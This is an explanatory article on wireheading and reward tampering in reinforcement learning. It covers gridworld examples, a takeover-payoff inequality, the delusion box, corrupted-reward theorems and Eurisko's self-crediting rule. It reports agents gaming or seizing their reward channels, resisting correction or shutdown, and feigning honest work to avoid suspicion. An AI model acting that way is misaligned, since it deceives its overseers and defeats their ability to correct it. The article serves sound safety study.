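# Wireheading in reinforcement learning, and how limited capability has hidden it

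## What wireheading is, and the argument about capability

Wireheading is taking control of whatever produces one's reward, to get the reward without the outcome it stands for. The word comes from neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed it for a problem with machines that learn from reward. A program that learns to do whatever raises a number can raise it by doing the intended task or by changing the number directly.

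For most of the field's history, programs rarely tampered with their reward signal. Several researchers have explained this by saying the programs were too weak to do it. On this view, people rarely manage it either, because their reward systems are inside the brain. This explanation is less comforting than the record itself, since growing capability could remove both protections. Understanding what the argument assumes requires some knowledge of how these programs learn and where their reward comes from.

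### Reinforcement learning through a cleaning robot

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The system isn't told the right action in advance, so it has to find it by trying. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats this trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's distinguishing features.

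A small simulation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) has all the parts of the problem. A cleaning robot moves about a floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. At each step the robot can move in one of four directions, vacuum, or lay a rug over the dirt on its square. It carries one load of dirt at a time and has to empty it at the bin. A simple sensor counts the squares where it detects no dirt, and the robot's reward is the rise in that count. Osei also added small hints for moving in a useful direction, in a form that leaves the best strategy unchanged. Osei wanted the robot to put the dirt in the bin, but the reward did not include that goal.

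The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Here a small neural network does the job: it takes in the floor plan, the robot's position and whether the robot is carrying dirt, and it puts out an estimated value for each of the six actions. Value means the reward to expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the average G that follows it. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ nears 1, the agent gives later rewards more weight, as the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains. Osei used 0.95, which makes a reward of 1 per step, forever, worth 20. At 0.99 it would be worth 100.

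With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a robot can earn more by covering dirt with rugs than by vacuuming it. Suppose two dirty squares are two steps apart and the bin is four steps from each. A robot that covers the first square earns 1 at once and can cover the second three steps later, for a total of 1 + 0.95³, or about 1.86. A robot that vacuums the first square also earns 1 at once, because the square then reads as clean. But it must make an unrewarded trip to the bin to empty its load before it can vacuum the second square. Its second reward therefore comes ten steps after the first, and its total is 1 + 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.60.

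During training, the robot acts at random at first, then increasingly by its own estimates. Meanwhile, an algorithm adjusts the network to move the estimate for each action closer to the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the resulting position. After 500 runs of 40 steps, Osei switched off the random actions to see what the robot had learned. It put down two rugs, delivered nothing to the bin, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor.

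Osei also wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random floors. The policy that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that always delivered averaged 23.9. Their rewards were nearly equal even though the first put nothing in the bin and the second put in 3.6 loads on average. Osei built this loophole on purpose and trained on a single floor plan, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

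Osei's robot is model-free, meaning that it repeats what earned reward before and cannot predict what an untried action would do. A model-based agent predicts the consequences of actions before choosing, so it could in principle work out what a rug could be used for without ever having laid one.

The other distinction is between training and use. After training, developers usually freeze the policy and deploy it. It no longer needs to receive rewards, but it keeps the habits it learned. In a language model, the policy is the network that produces the text and the tool calls (commands to other programs). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits learned in training and "specification gaming" for exploiting a flawed task description in deployment.

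### Where the reward comes from

Textbook diagrams show reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent by convention, because reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible way to set up a problem, but it doesn't prevent a real agent from tampering with the computation. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that even something as abstract as a board-game score "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors". The reward channel is everything between events in the world and the number that reaches the learner.

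The cleaning robot's channel consists of only a sensor, a program that counts clean squares, and the memory that holds the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides such a channel into the program that computes the reward, the equipment that feeds it information, and sometimes a way for users to update the program. An agent could interfere with any of these. Interference is also possible in a video game, where the score is just a variable inside the software. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

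Training on human ratings makes the channel longer. People compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores far more answers than anyone could read. The channel now includes the raters and their attention, the stored ratings and the reward model, and a model can exploit errors anywhere along it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes models that reach high scores with incoherent text. An agent might also influence the ratings from which the reward model learns, which Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering. Amodei and colleagues worried most about arrangements in which an agent's reward passes through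 a person, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Developers can do without raters when a program can check the answer. For example, a model writes code, a set of tests runs, and the model earns a reward if the code passes. The grader (whatever program, model or person does the scoring) then consists of files: the tests, the script that runs them, and the record of the result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) sets up this situation. Hacking in that setup means altering the test file, which can be detected by comparing the file before and after. A coding agent may need only the editing commands it already uses for its work to tamper with its grader, whereas a cleaning robot would have to learn something quite new to open up its own sensor.

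### Gaming, tampering, wireheading, reward-seeking

The cleaning robot also serves to separate four terms that writers often run together.

| Term | What the cleaning robot would be doing |
|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Laying rugs over dirt, while the sensor and the counting program work exactly as built |
| Reward tampering | Taping over the sensor, editing the counting program, or stopping a technician from correcting it |
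| Wireheading | Fixing the count at its maximum by such means while the floor stays dirty |
| Reward-seeking | Choosing actions by what it believes the sensor will credit, even if that means cleaning perfectly |

Reward gaming exploits a flaw in the reward rule without changing the rule or its machinery. Reward tampering changes the process that computes or delivers the reward. In machines, tampering and wireheading mostly coincide, but tampering is any such interference, while wireheading is interference that earns reward without the intended outcome. The term "wireheading" also applies to brains. The blocked technician is in the table because Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update to the reward function as tampering, even though the agent has altered nothing.

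Some cases are hard to classify as tampering or gaming. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. Shutting off the camera counts as tampering because it interferes with the channel. But covering the mess with a rug also changes what the sensor can pick up. Everitt and colleagues define one type of tampering as inappropriate influence on the information that reaches the reward function, so one could argue that using the rug qualifies too. It seems cleaner to ask whether the agent has changed the measuring equipment or only the thing measured, and by that test covering the mess is gaming.

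Whether a model is reward-seeking depends on why it behaves as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI company OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal picture of its grader and adapts what it does to what it thinks that grader will reward. Osei's robot games its reward completely but does not qualify, because it has merely learned which actions were rewarded. Højmark and colleagues exclude, for the same reason, a well-known program for the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled and crashed into targets for points without finishing the race. A reward-seeker under a good grader, however, does what its developers hoped and never hacks anything. Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp, because a model's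 awareness of its situation comes in degrees.

Papers do not all follow this scheme. "Reward hacking" works best as an umbrella term for gaming and tampering, and Amodei and colleagues use it roughly this way, with wireheading as one variety. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and divides the field into flaws in the scoring rule and holes in the learning environment, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six types of reward hacking, with reward tampering and wireheading as separate entries, and defines wireheading as an agent modifying its own reward processing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws a simpler contrast between a summary-writing program that raises its score by writing better summaries and one that does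 so by controlling the measurement. To interpret a claim about how common "reward hacking" is, readers need to know which of these behaviours the author counted.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that weakness has hidden the problem can now be set out in steps.

1. Reinforcement learning favours whatever brings reward, however the agent obtains it.
2. The reward channel is a physical thing, made of sensors, code, files and people, and an agent's actions can influence it.
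3. Influencing it takes abilities, such as understanding where the reward comes from and having some means of reaching it.
4. Past programs lacked these abilities, which is why cases of wireheading by machines are rare.
5. People are capable enough in general, but their reward systems lie inside the brain, where they cannot easily get at them.
6. As machines grow more capable, they acquire what they lacked.

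It follows that capable reinforcement learners will tend to take over their reward channels, and that good behaviour in weak learners is little evidence that strong ones will behave well.

The argument starts from the premise that a reinforcement learner has the explicit goal of maximising its total reward "any way it can", as Sotala and Yampolskiy put it in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for controlling machines of human-level ability or above. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, goes a little further and calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wishes to maximise reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell connected this incentive to the physical channel that delivers reward in conference slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017). He wrote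 that rewards in a real problem come from the environment, so the agent hijacks the mechanism that generates them.

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) wrote that organisms cannot fake their built-in reward signals because they are "too dumb to know how". He thought simple learners might do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb for ever. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggested that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that this might be why researchers had studied the problem so little.

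In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called machine examples of wireheading "very rare" and attributed this to the limited capabilities of existing systems. He gave two examples, both from Eurisko, a discovery program of the late 1970s. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still judged that current agents "mostly lack the capability for serious tampering". As a possible exception, they mentioned the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more likes.

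Yampolskiy is also the source for the premise about people. He observed that humans and higher animals do not typically have direct access to their own biological machinery, whether in the genes or in the neurons, and he expected science to change this before long. The premise has a particular job in the argument. People are far more capable than any program of 2014 was, and most of them do not spend their lives stimulating their reward centres. If capability alone led to wireheading they would be an obvious counterexample, so the argument needs some other reason for their restraint. (Yampolskiy also used the word in a looser sense, in which people wirehead all the time: they take drugs, counterfeit money, buy favourable reviews and break into school computers to change their grades.)

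Yampolskiy thought that hiding the reward function from the agent, or building it into hardware, would likely work for early agents below human level but would likely backfire with superintelligent ones. A superintelligent system would probably break any security in its way or get in through a third party, and if it realised that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them by any means necessary. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argued that designers must arrange the world so that the learner gets no reward unless human goals are met, and that the learner stays safe only as long as they can enforce this. Everitt and colleagues also expected tampering to become more common as agents improved.

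Tomasik should not be counted among the supporters of this conclusion. He gave two reasons why an agent might leave its reward signal alone. It might be too stupid to tamper with it, or it might have goals about the outside world and be clever enough to see that faking its reward would leave them unmet, and so refuse. He called the argument speculative and said that experiments might prove it wrong. If he is right, more capability makes some agents less likely to wirehead, and the effect of capability depends largely on whether a given agent is maximising its reward or something else.

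## Why an agent that maximises reward would take over its source

The argument that an agent would take over its reward channel is simplest for an agent that really does maximise the reward it receives. Such an agent compares plans only by the discounted total reward it expects from each, so it has no other reason to prefer honest work. It will take over the channel if it expects a higher total from doing so than from any other plan.

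### When a takeover pays

Suppose an agent receives a reward of r per step forever for honest work, where the maximum possible reward is 1. It could instead spend d steps preparing a takeover, receiving no reward in the meantime. The takeover succeeds with probability p, in which case the agent receives 1 at every later step. If it fails, the agent receives nothing more, perhaps because its operators have switched it off.

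With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so honest work is worth r/(1 − γ). The takeover offers the full 1 per step, but only with probability p, and each of the d steps of delay multiplies its value by γ. It is therefore worth p × γᵈ/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears in both values and cancels, so the takeover is the better plan whenever

p × γᵈ > r

Here are three agents for which honest work pays 0.6 per step:

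| Discount factor γ | Steps of preparation d | γᵈ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 1.64 (impossible) |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The first agent never attempts a takeover, because even one that was certain to work would come too late to be worth the wait. If the same agent becomes skilled enough to prepare in 20 steps, it will try as soon as its chance of success passes 73%. The third agent is as slow as the first but more far-sighted, and it will try once its chance passes 66%. All three have the same objective, but someone who had watched only the first would have seen an agent doing its job and no sign of what it would do if it were more skilled or more far-sighted.

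The discount factor also limits how long an agent can prepare before the preparation stops being worthwhile. With r at 0.6 and success certain, the limit is 9 steps when γ is 0.95, the value Osei used for the cleaning robot, 50 steps when it is 0.99, and 510 when it is 0.999. An agent with a γ of 0 would not spend even one step on preparation, and *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training agents over short horizons, relies on this.

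Greater capability also tends to raise r, because a more skilled agent usually earns more from honest work. If r rises to 0.9, the second agent in the table would need a 110% chance of success to justify a takeover, so it goes back to being honest. The argument about capability therefore holds only if takeover skills improve faster than the reward from honest work. In the long run, takeover is the better choice in the model, because p × γᵈ approaches 1 as the agent becomes quick and reliable. Honest work can match that only if it earns the maximum reward at every step.

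In the extreme case, a takeover is always available, takes no time and never fails, so d is 0, p is 1, and the condition becomes 1 > r. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves that such a takeover beats honest work at every discount factor, including 0. Each step of honest work gives up at least 1 − r immediately, and the agent can never make up the loss because an agent that has taken over already receives the maximum reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an agent that can fix its future reward above anything it could get from legitimate work.

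A small experiment in the self-evaluation paper comes close to this extreme. Two language models graded their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. In that condition, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for one-sentence news summaries climbed to about 0.95, while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, quality reached about 0.20. Both models are small by current standards, but giving oneself full marks takes no skill, so limited capability protects a reward channel only if the channel is hard to reach.

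### How the result depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that an agent loses all its future reward if its attempt fails. If failure only returned the agent to its task, the second agent in the table would try once its chance of success reached 33%, instead of 73%. The prospect of losing all future reward therefore accounts for much of its restraint.

The threat of shutdown can also give an agent a reason to take over. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considered a related case in which the reward per step is the same before and after a takeover, so the agent gains only by escaping human control. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and people shut the agent down with a probability of 1% at each step. Staying under their control is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and freedom from the next step onward is worth 99.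 The agent would accept a one-off loss of up to about 49 steps' reward to get free. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which makes the takeover look better than it would in practice.

Adding the same 1% risk to the example in the table lowers the second agent's threshold from 73% to 37%, even if shutdown during the preparation counts as a failure. Honest work is worth less to an agent that its operators may switch off at random, however well it behaves, so the agent has less to lose.

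The inequality assumes that a takeover brings at most the highest reward that honest work could ever bring, but a reward channel may accept much larger numbers. *AIXIjs* demonstrates this with an agent that searches a small maze for a dispenser that gives 100 units of reward at a time. One tile in the maze lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶. Honest work is worth almost nothing by comparison, so even a tiny chance of success would justify attempting a takeover.

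The agent in this *AIXIjs* demonstration can plan only six steps ahead. It looks for the dispenser, as intended, until the tile comes within six steps, and then it heads straight for the tile. Once there, it stops looking for the dispenser, since every action now brings the same enormous reward. Its objective and discount factor did not change. It had behaved as intended at first because the tile was beyond its planning range.

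Tampering is much less attractive if the total reward it can yield is limited. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Solving the task earned a reward of up to 1. The agent also had three internal "needs", which grew over time, and it earned extra reward whenever it reduced them. Since each extra reward equals the fall in the overall level of need, the extra rewards in an episode cannot add up to more than the starting level, 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agent a button that reset all three needs to zero.

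Metoyer calculates that an ideal agent would press this button only once or twice per episode and still solve the task, because solving it always yields more than 0.75 overall. A standard learning algorithm learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a further test with a penalty of 0.1 per press, the algorithm learned the task in every run.

Metoyer reports that the failed agents' actions stayed close to random, so this looks more like a learner that got stuck than one that had found a better plan. Still, the inequality is a poor guide to what a particular learning algorithm will do, because it describes the best plan for a given reward, which training may not find. In Metoyer's test, tampering disrupted learning even though the agent had no reward incentive to abandon the task.

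The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting. An agent that would not gain from a takeover today may expect to gain from one later, and it can keep collecting its ordinary reward until then. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the reward available after a takeover could be so large that the agent would pursue its ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. This argument applies only to an agent that can foresee the opportunity and understands that people are watching.

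### The delusion box

The inequality takes the odds of success as given. Another way to study the incentive is to remove every practical obstacle and see which agents still leave their inputs alone. In 2011, Ring and Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a hypothetical device they called the delusion box.

The box sits between the world and the agent, and everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through it. At each step the agent acts on the world and supplies a short program for the box to run on the incoming observations. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any time with one that outputs whatever the agent likes. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who worked on the same problem, considered this an exact counterpart of the original rat experiment. He pointed out in *Wireheading, the Delusion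 Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that in both cases the subject's own action raises the reward it receives.

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected return. No real computer could run it. Its use here is that it has none of the weaknesses that might keep a real program honest, so differences in behaviour must come from what each agent is trying to achieve. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to *Delusion Box*, a short online entry.)

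Ring and Orseau compared four agents. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It does not need to be certain that the box exists. If honest work yields an average reward of r, they show that the agent will use the box once it believes the box exists with a probability above 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner. For r = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71, whereas the takeover inequality with no delay gives 0.6. Their threshold is higher because they allow for the possibility that, in a world without a box, honest work would have yielded the full reward of 1.

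The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Its observations determine whether the goal counts as reached, so it can use the box to show itself a world in which it has succeeded. Suppose actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it convincingly takes three. The agent will then use the box even if it assigns only a 1 in 128 probability to the box being real.

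The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it sets the box to produce something perfectly predictable. This requires blocking out the real world, which the goal-seeking agent must also do. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can keep receiving accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau remark that this makes it different from a human drug user.

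The fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it prefers observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself, so using the box interferes with its goal. Ring and Orseau concluded that it would not use the box consistently, and suggested that a knowledge-seeking design might be the most suitable one for a general artificial intelligence.

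*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this conclusion depends on what the box can produce. If the box could generate truly random observations, an agent drawn to the unexpected might find them attractive. *AIXIjs* tested a similar situation by putting a source of random noise next to the starting point of three kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. Two stopped exploring and watched the noise. The third, which values only a reduction in its own uncertainty, ignored the noise and explored normally. So a preference for knowledge protects an agent only if its designers define knowledge correctly.

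Hibbard also observed, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that Ring and Orseau's arguments are formal in style but not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau say much the same, and label most of their results "statements" and "arguments". Hibbard also complained that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised to help people build agents for ordinary tasks.

### True reward and observed reward

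Ring and Orseau's agents know, or come to believe, that they can falsify their inputs. A real learner, however, may be unable to tell which of its rewards are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) sets up a framework for this problem.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues split this reward into a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. For each state, a corruption function takes the true reward and returns the observed one. The two are equal where the reward channel works properly.

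In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In that state, the corruption function maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1. Wireheading can be described the same way, as a set of states in which the agent has taken control of the reward channel and the observed reward no longer depends on the true one. The framework also covers accidental faults such as software bugs, and the mathematics is the same whether or not the agent caused the corruption.

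Regret measures failure as the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that if the true reward and the corruption could each be anything, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where it observes a reward of 0.9. At least two different worlds would produce these observations.

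| | Observed reward | True reward if the shower reading is false | True reward if the kitchen reading is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In each place, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Because the robot sees the same thing in both worlds, it must behave the same way in both. Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers earns a true reward of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. One that always bakes earns 90 and 10. Each of these robots earns the most possible in one world and falls 90 short in the other. A robot that divides its time equally earns 45 and 55, which is 45 short of the best possible result in each world. That is half the worst-case loss of the other two robots, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

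Everitt and colleagues prove the general theorem in the same way. For any world, they construct a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption is adjusted so that every observation stays the same. Any reward an agent gains in one world is therefore reward it misses in the other. They did not find this surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem rules out a general method for detecting false rewards from the rewards alone. Designers have to supply some other knowledge, such as that certain states are safe, and the paper's proposed remedies all start from assumptions of this kind.

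A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent can fail badly even when corruption is rare. It compares an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. In some environments with at most two corrupted states, both do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupted, each can lose up to 0.9 of true reward per step in the long run. The second agent fails because it cannot check its evidence, and the state that looks best to it may be a corrupted one.

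In the published version, Everitt and colleagues also ran a simple test on a grid of 25 squares. Some squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupted square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard model-free learner, which made one move in ten at random, ended up spending nearly all its time on the corrupted square. Its observed reward averaged 0.924 per step and its true reward 0.0092. The learner came across the square while exploring, not by planning, and kept returning because the observed reward was higher.

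### What the agent has to want

The no-free-lunch theorem holds for any agent that learns about its task only through the observed reward, whatever its aim. The arguments that predict a takeover require the stronger assumption that the agent aims to maximise the reward it receives. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents extend this assumption slightly, since they pursue other quantities that they compute from their observations. Each of these agents achieves its aim once it receives the right inputs.

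*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, because that is the best way it knows to get the reward. A sufficiently intelligent one will notice that it could alter its sensors to report a win every time. If it wins 80% of its games and loses the rest, honest play yields an average reward of 0.6 per game, while altering its sensors yields 1.

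A second, equally intelligent agent gives the same scores to positions on the board instead. To evaluate an action, it estimates how likely each position is to result and multiplies by that position's score. This calculation does not use the reward signal. The agent can predict just as accurately that altered sensors would report a win, but that report does not change the score of a lost position. Everitt and Hutter liken the difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers a lifetime of pleasant illusions, which the first agent would enter and the second would refuse.

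The second agent is the kind that Tomasik thought might refuse to fake its reward. The mathematical results cannot show which of the two agents a training process will produce, because each result assumes what the agent wants. Finding out requires studying trained systems.

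## What an agent must be able to do before it can take over its reward

The takeover inequality includes an agent's chance of success and the number of steps it needs to prepare. Neither is a simple measure of intelligence. A program that plays a game better than any person can have no chance of altering its own score, while a much cruder program can alter its score by accident. To take over its reward and keep it, an agent needs actions that can reach the reward channel, a representation of that channel, a way to discover how to reach it, the ability to plan through steps that earn no reward, and a way to keep the gain when people try to correct it.

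The best-known reinforcement learners of the 2010s played Atari video games, and they lacked nearly all of this. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used a typical set-up for one of these games, Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. The program received the raw pixels on the screen and, at each step, chose one of eighteen actions, all of them ways of moving or shooting.

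### Reaching the channel and representing it

The score in Riverraid is a number in a computer's memory. The program's eighteen actions can change it only through the rules of the game, and the program has no way to open a file, run a command or write to the people in charge of the experiment. Unless a bug connects the controls to the memory, as one did in Super Mario, the program cannot take over its reward, and neither could a far more intelligent program with the same actions.

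Designers do not always know what an agent's actions can reach, however. Amodei and colleagues mention a circuit designed by a genetic algorithm, a method that mutates designs and keeps the best. The circuit was supposed to keep time, but it became a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Some of the Riverraid agents also found a bug their designers had missed. In one version of the task, they earned reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the bug let them hold the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on. The agents could exploit this bug with their eighteen actions, but they could not rewrite the score.

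The Atari program also had no representation of its reward channel. Nothing on the screen showed what computed its reward or where.

To take over its reward, an agent has to know what the reward depends on. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists what an agent might replace: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the agent's observations, or the function that produces those observations. If the reward depends on what the agent believes, it might also edit its beliefs or the procedure that updates them. But falsifying its observations, for example, gains an agent nothing if a separate device measures the world and sets the reward.

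Yampolskiy, by contrast, thought the reinforcement learners of his day were prone to wireheading because they could not model themselves and so lacked self-control. The two views are compatible, since an agent with no model of itself can neither plan a takeover of its reward nor recognise one it has stumbled into.

### Finding the route

Suppose a takeover requires 8 particular actions in the right order, and 10 actions are available at each step. There are 10⁸ sequences, so an agent that acts at random succeeds once in 100 million attempts on average. An agent that picks each step correctly half the time succeeds on average once in 2⁸, or 256, attempts. An agent that can read the code and work out the sequence may need only one attempt.

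The average number of attempts depends on both the agent's accuracy and the length of the route:

| Chance of picking each step correctly | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | 10,000 | 100 million | 10 million billion |
| 50% | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

On the eight-step route, the half-accurate agent is five times as accurate at each step as the random agent and needs about 390,000 times fewer attempts. A steady improvement in skill can therefore look like a new behaviour appearing suddenly. A developer who watched a million attempts by each agent would have about a 1% chance of seeing the random agent succeed at all, but would see the half-accurate agent succeed about 3,900 times.

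Random search can work when attempts are fast. A simulator that runs 1,000 attempts per second gets through 100 million in a little over a day, though the sixteen-step route would take it about 300,000 years. If each correct step earned a partial reward, the agent could find the eight actions one at a time, in at most 80 tries. Designers often add partial rewards to ordinary tasks, but the steps towards a takeover normally bring no reward until the last.

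Game-playing programs of the 2010s mostly explored by making occasional random moves. *AIXIjs* tested this method in a maze of 100 squares with a single reward dispenser. A model-free learner that chose a random move one time in twenty rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. A learner that rarely finds its intended reward is unlikely to find a long route to its reward channel.

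An agent may have to find a way to take over its reward only once, though. Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent with an easy source of high reward would not be inclined to stop using it. Language models can show a similar pattern even without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that remembered their earlier games of Wordle often took several games to find a planted hack, then almost always used it again.

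### Planning ahead and keeping the gain

An agent can know how to take over its reward and still not do it, because it does not plan far enough ahead. *AIXIjs* includes a small test of this planning limit that does not involve tampering. An agent with perfect knowledge of its environment can collect 4 points at every step, or collect nothing for five steps and 1,000 points on the sixth. It waits for the 1,000 if it plans at least six steps ahead, and otherwise it collects less.

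Planning further ahead takes a lot of computation. With four possible moves, there are 4,096 plans of six steps and nearly 17 million of twelve. In the *AIXIjs* mazes, a longer planning range made little difference by itself because the planner could not sample enough of the extra plans. Majha and colleagues used the same software to build wireheading tests in mazes of 7 to 20 squares a side. Their agents sometimes missed an opportunity to wirehead, but took it consistently when they could plan far enough ahead. Most Atari programs were model-free and did not plan. Their value estimates could guide them through unrewarded steps only if they had already found the reward at the end.

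The Atari programs also had no way to protect a gain in reward from their developers, who could stop a run, fix the bug and start again with a new copy. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that companies could catch an obviously broken advertising algorithm in testing, or replace it when its results were bad, and lose only some revenue.

How much this matters to the agent depends on how much reward it loses when people correct it. With a discount factor of 0.99, maximum reward for 100 steps is worth 63% of maximum reward forever. If people switched the agent off after those 100 steps, even an instant and certain takeover would earn barely more than doing the intended task at 0.6 per step. If they only repaired the channel and put the agent back to work, it would have lost nothing by trying. An agent therefore needs to resist correction to keep control of its reward, but not to tamper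 with it.

### Cases before language-model agents

The oldest documented case of a program taking over its reward involved almost no understanding. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that made discoveries with heuristics, or rules of thumb, which could modify concepts and one another. Each rule had a "worth" of up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. One of the first rules Eurisko created rose to 999, and Lenat couldn't see why it was so good until he monitored it and found that, after the program made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

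Eurisko produced new rules by altering old ones and favoured those with high worth. Its rules could write to the record of who had discovered what, and one rule added its own name, which took only a small edit. This was tampering, because the rule falsified the record that determined its worth, and it was also wireheading, because the rule itself discovered nothing. Nothing in Lenat's description suggests that the program had any concept of cheating, although the journalist George Johnson wrote that the rule had, in effect, learned to cheat (Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*).

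Eurisko's rules could modify all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added, until he moved a small part of the program into a protected layer. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but its attempts always produced bugs, which he blamed partly on its poor understanding of programming. It did manage to corrupt its own credit system, probably because that took only one simple change.

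Lenat also reported that Eurisko once produced a rule that classified all machine-made rules as bad and marked them for removal. This rule was one of the first that Eurisko removed, which ended the problem. No reward was involved, so this was neither gaming nor wireheading.

In Yampolskiy's other example from Eurisko, the program supposedly changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. That would be tampering with the reward rule itself. Yampolskiy credits the story to Lenat's 1983 work, but it does not appear in the Eurisko paper, so the self-crediting rule is the better documented example.

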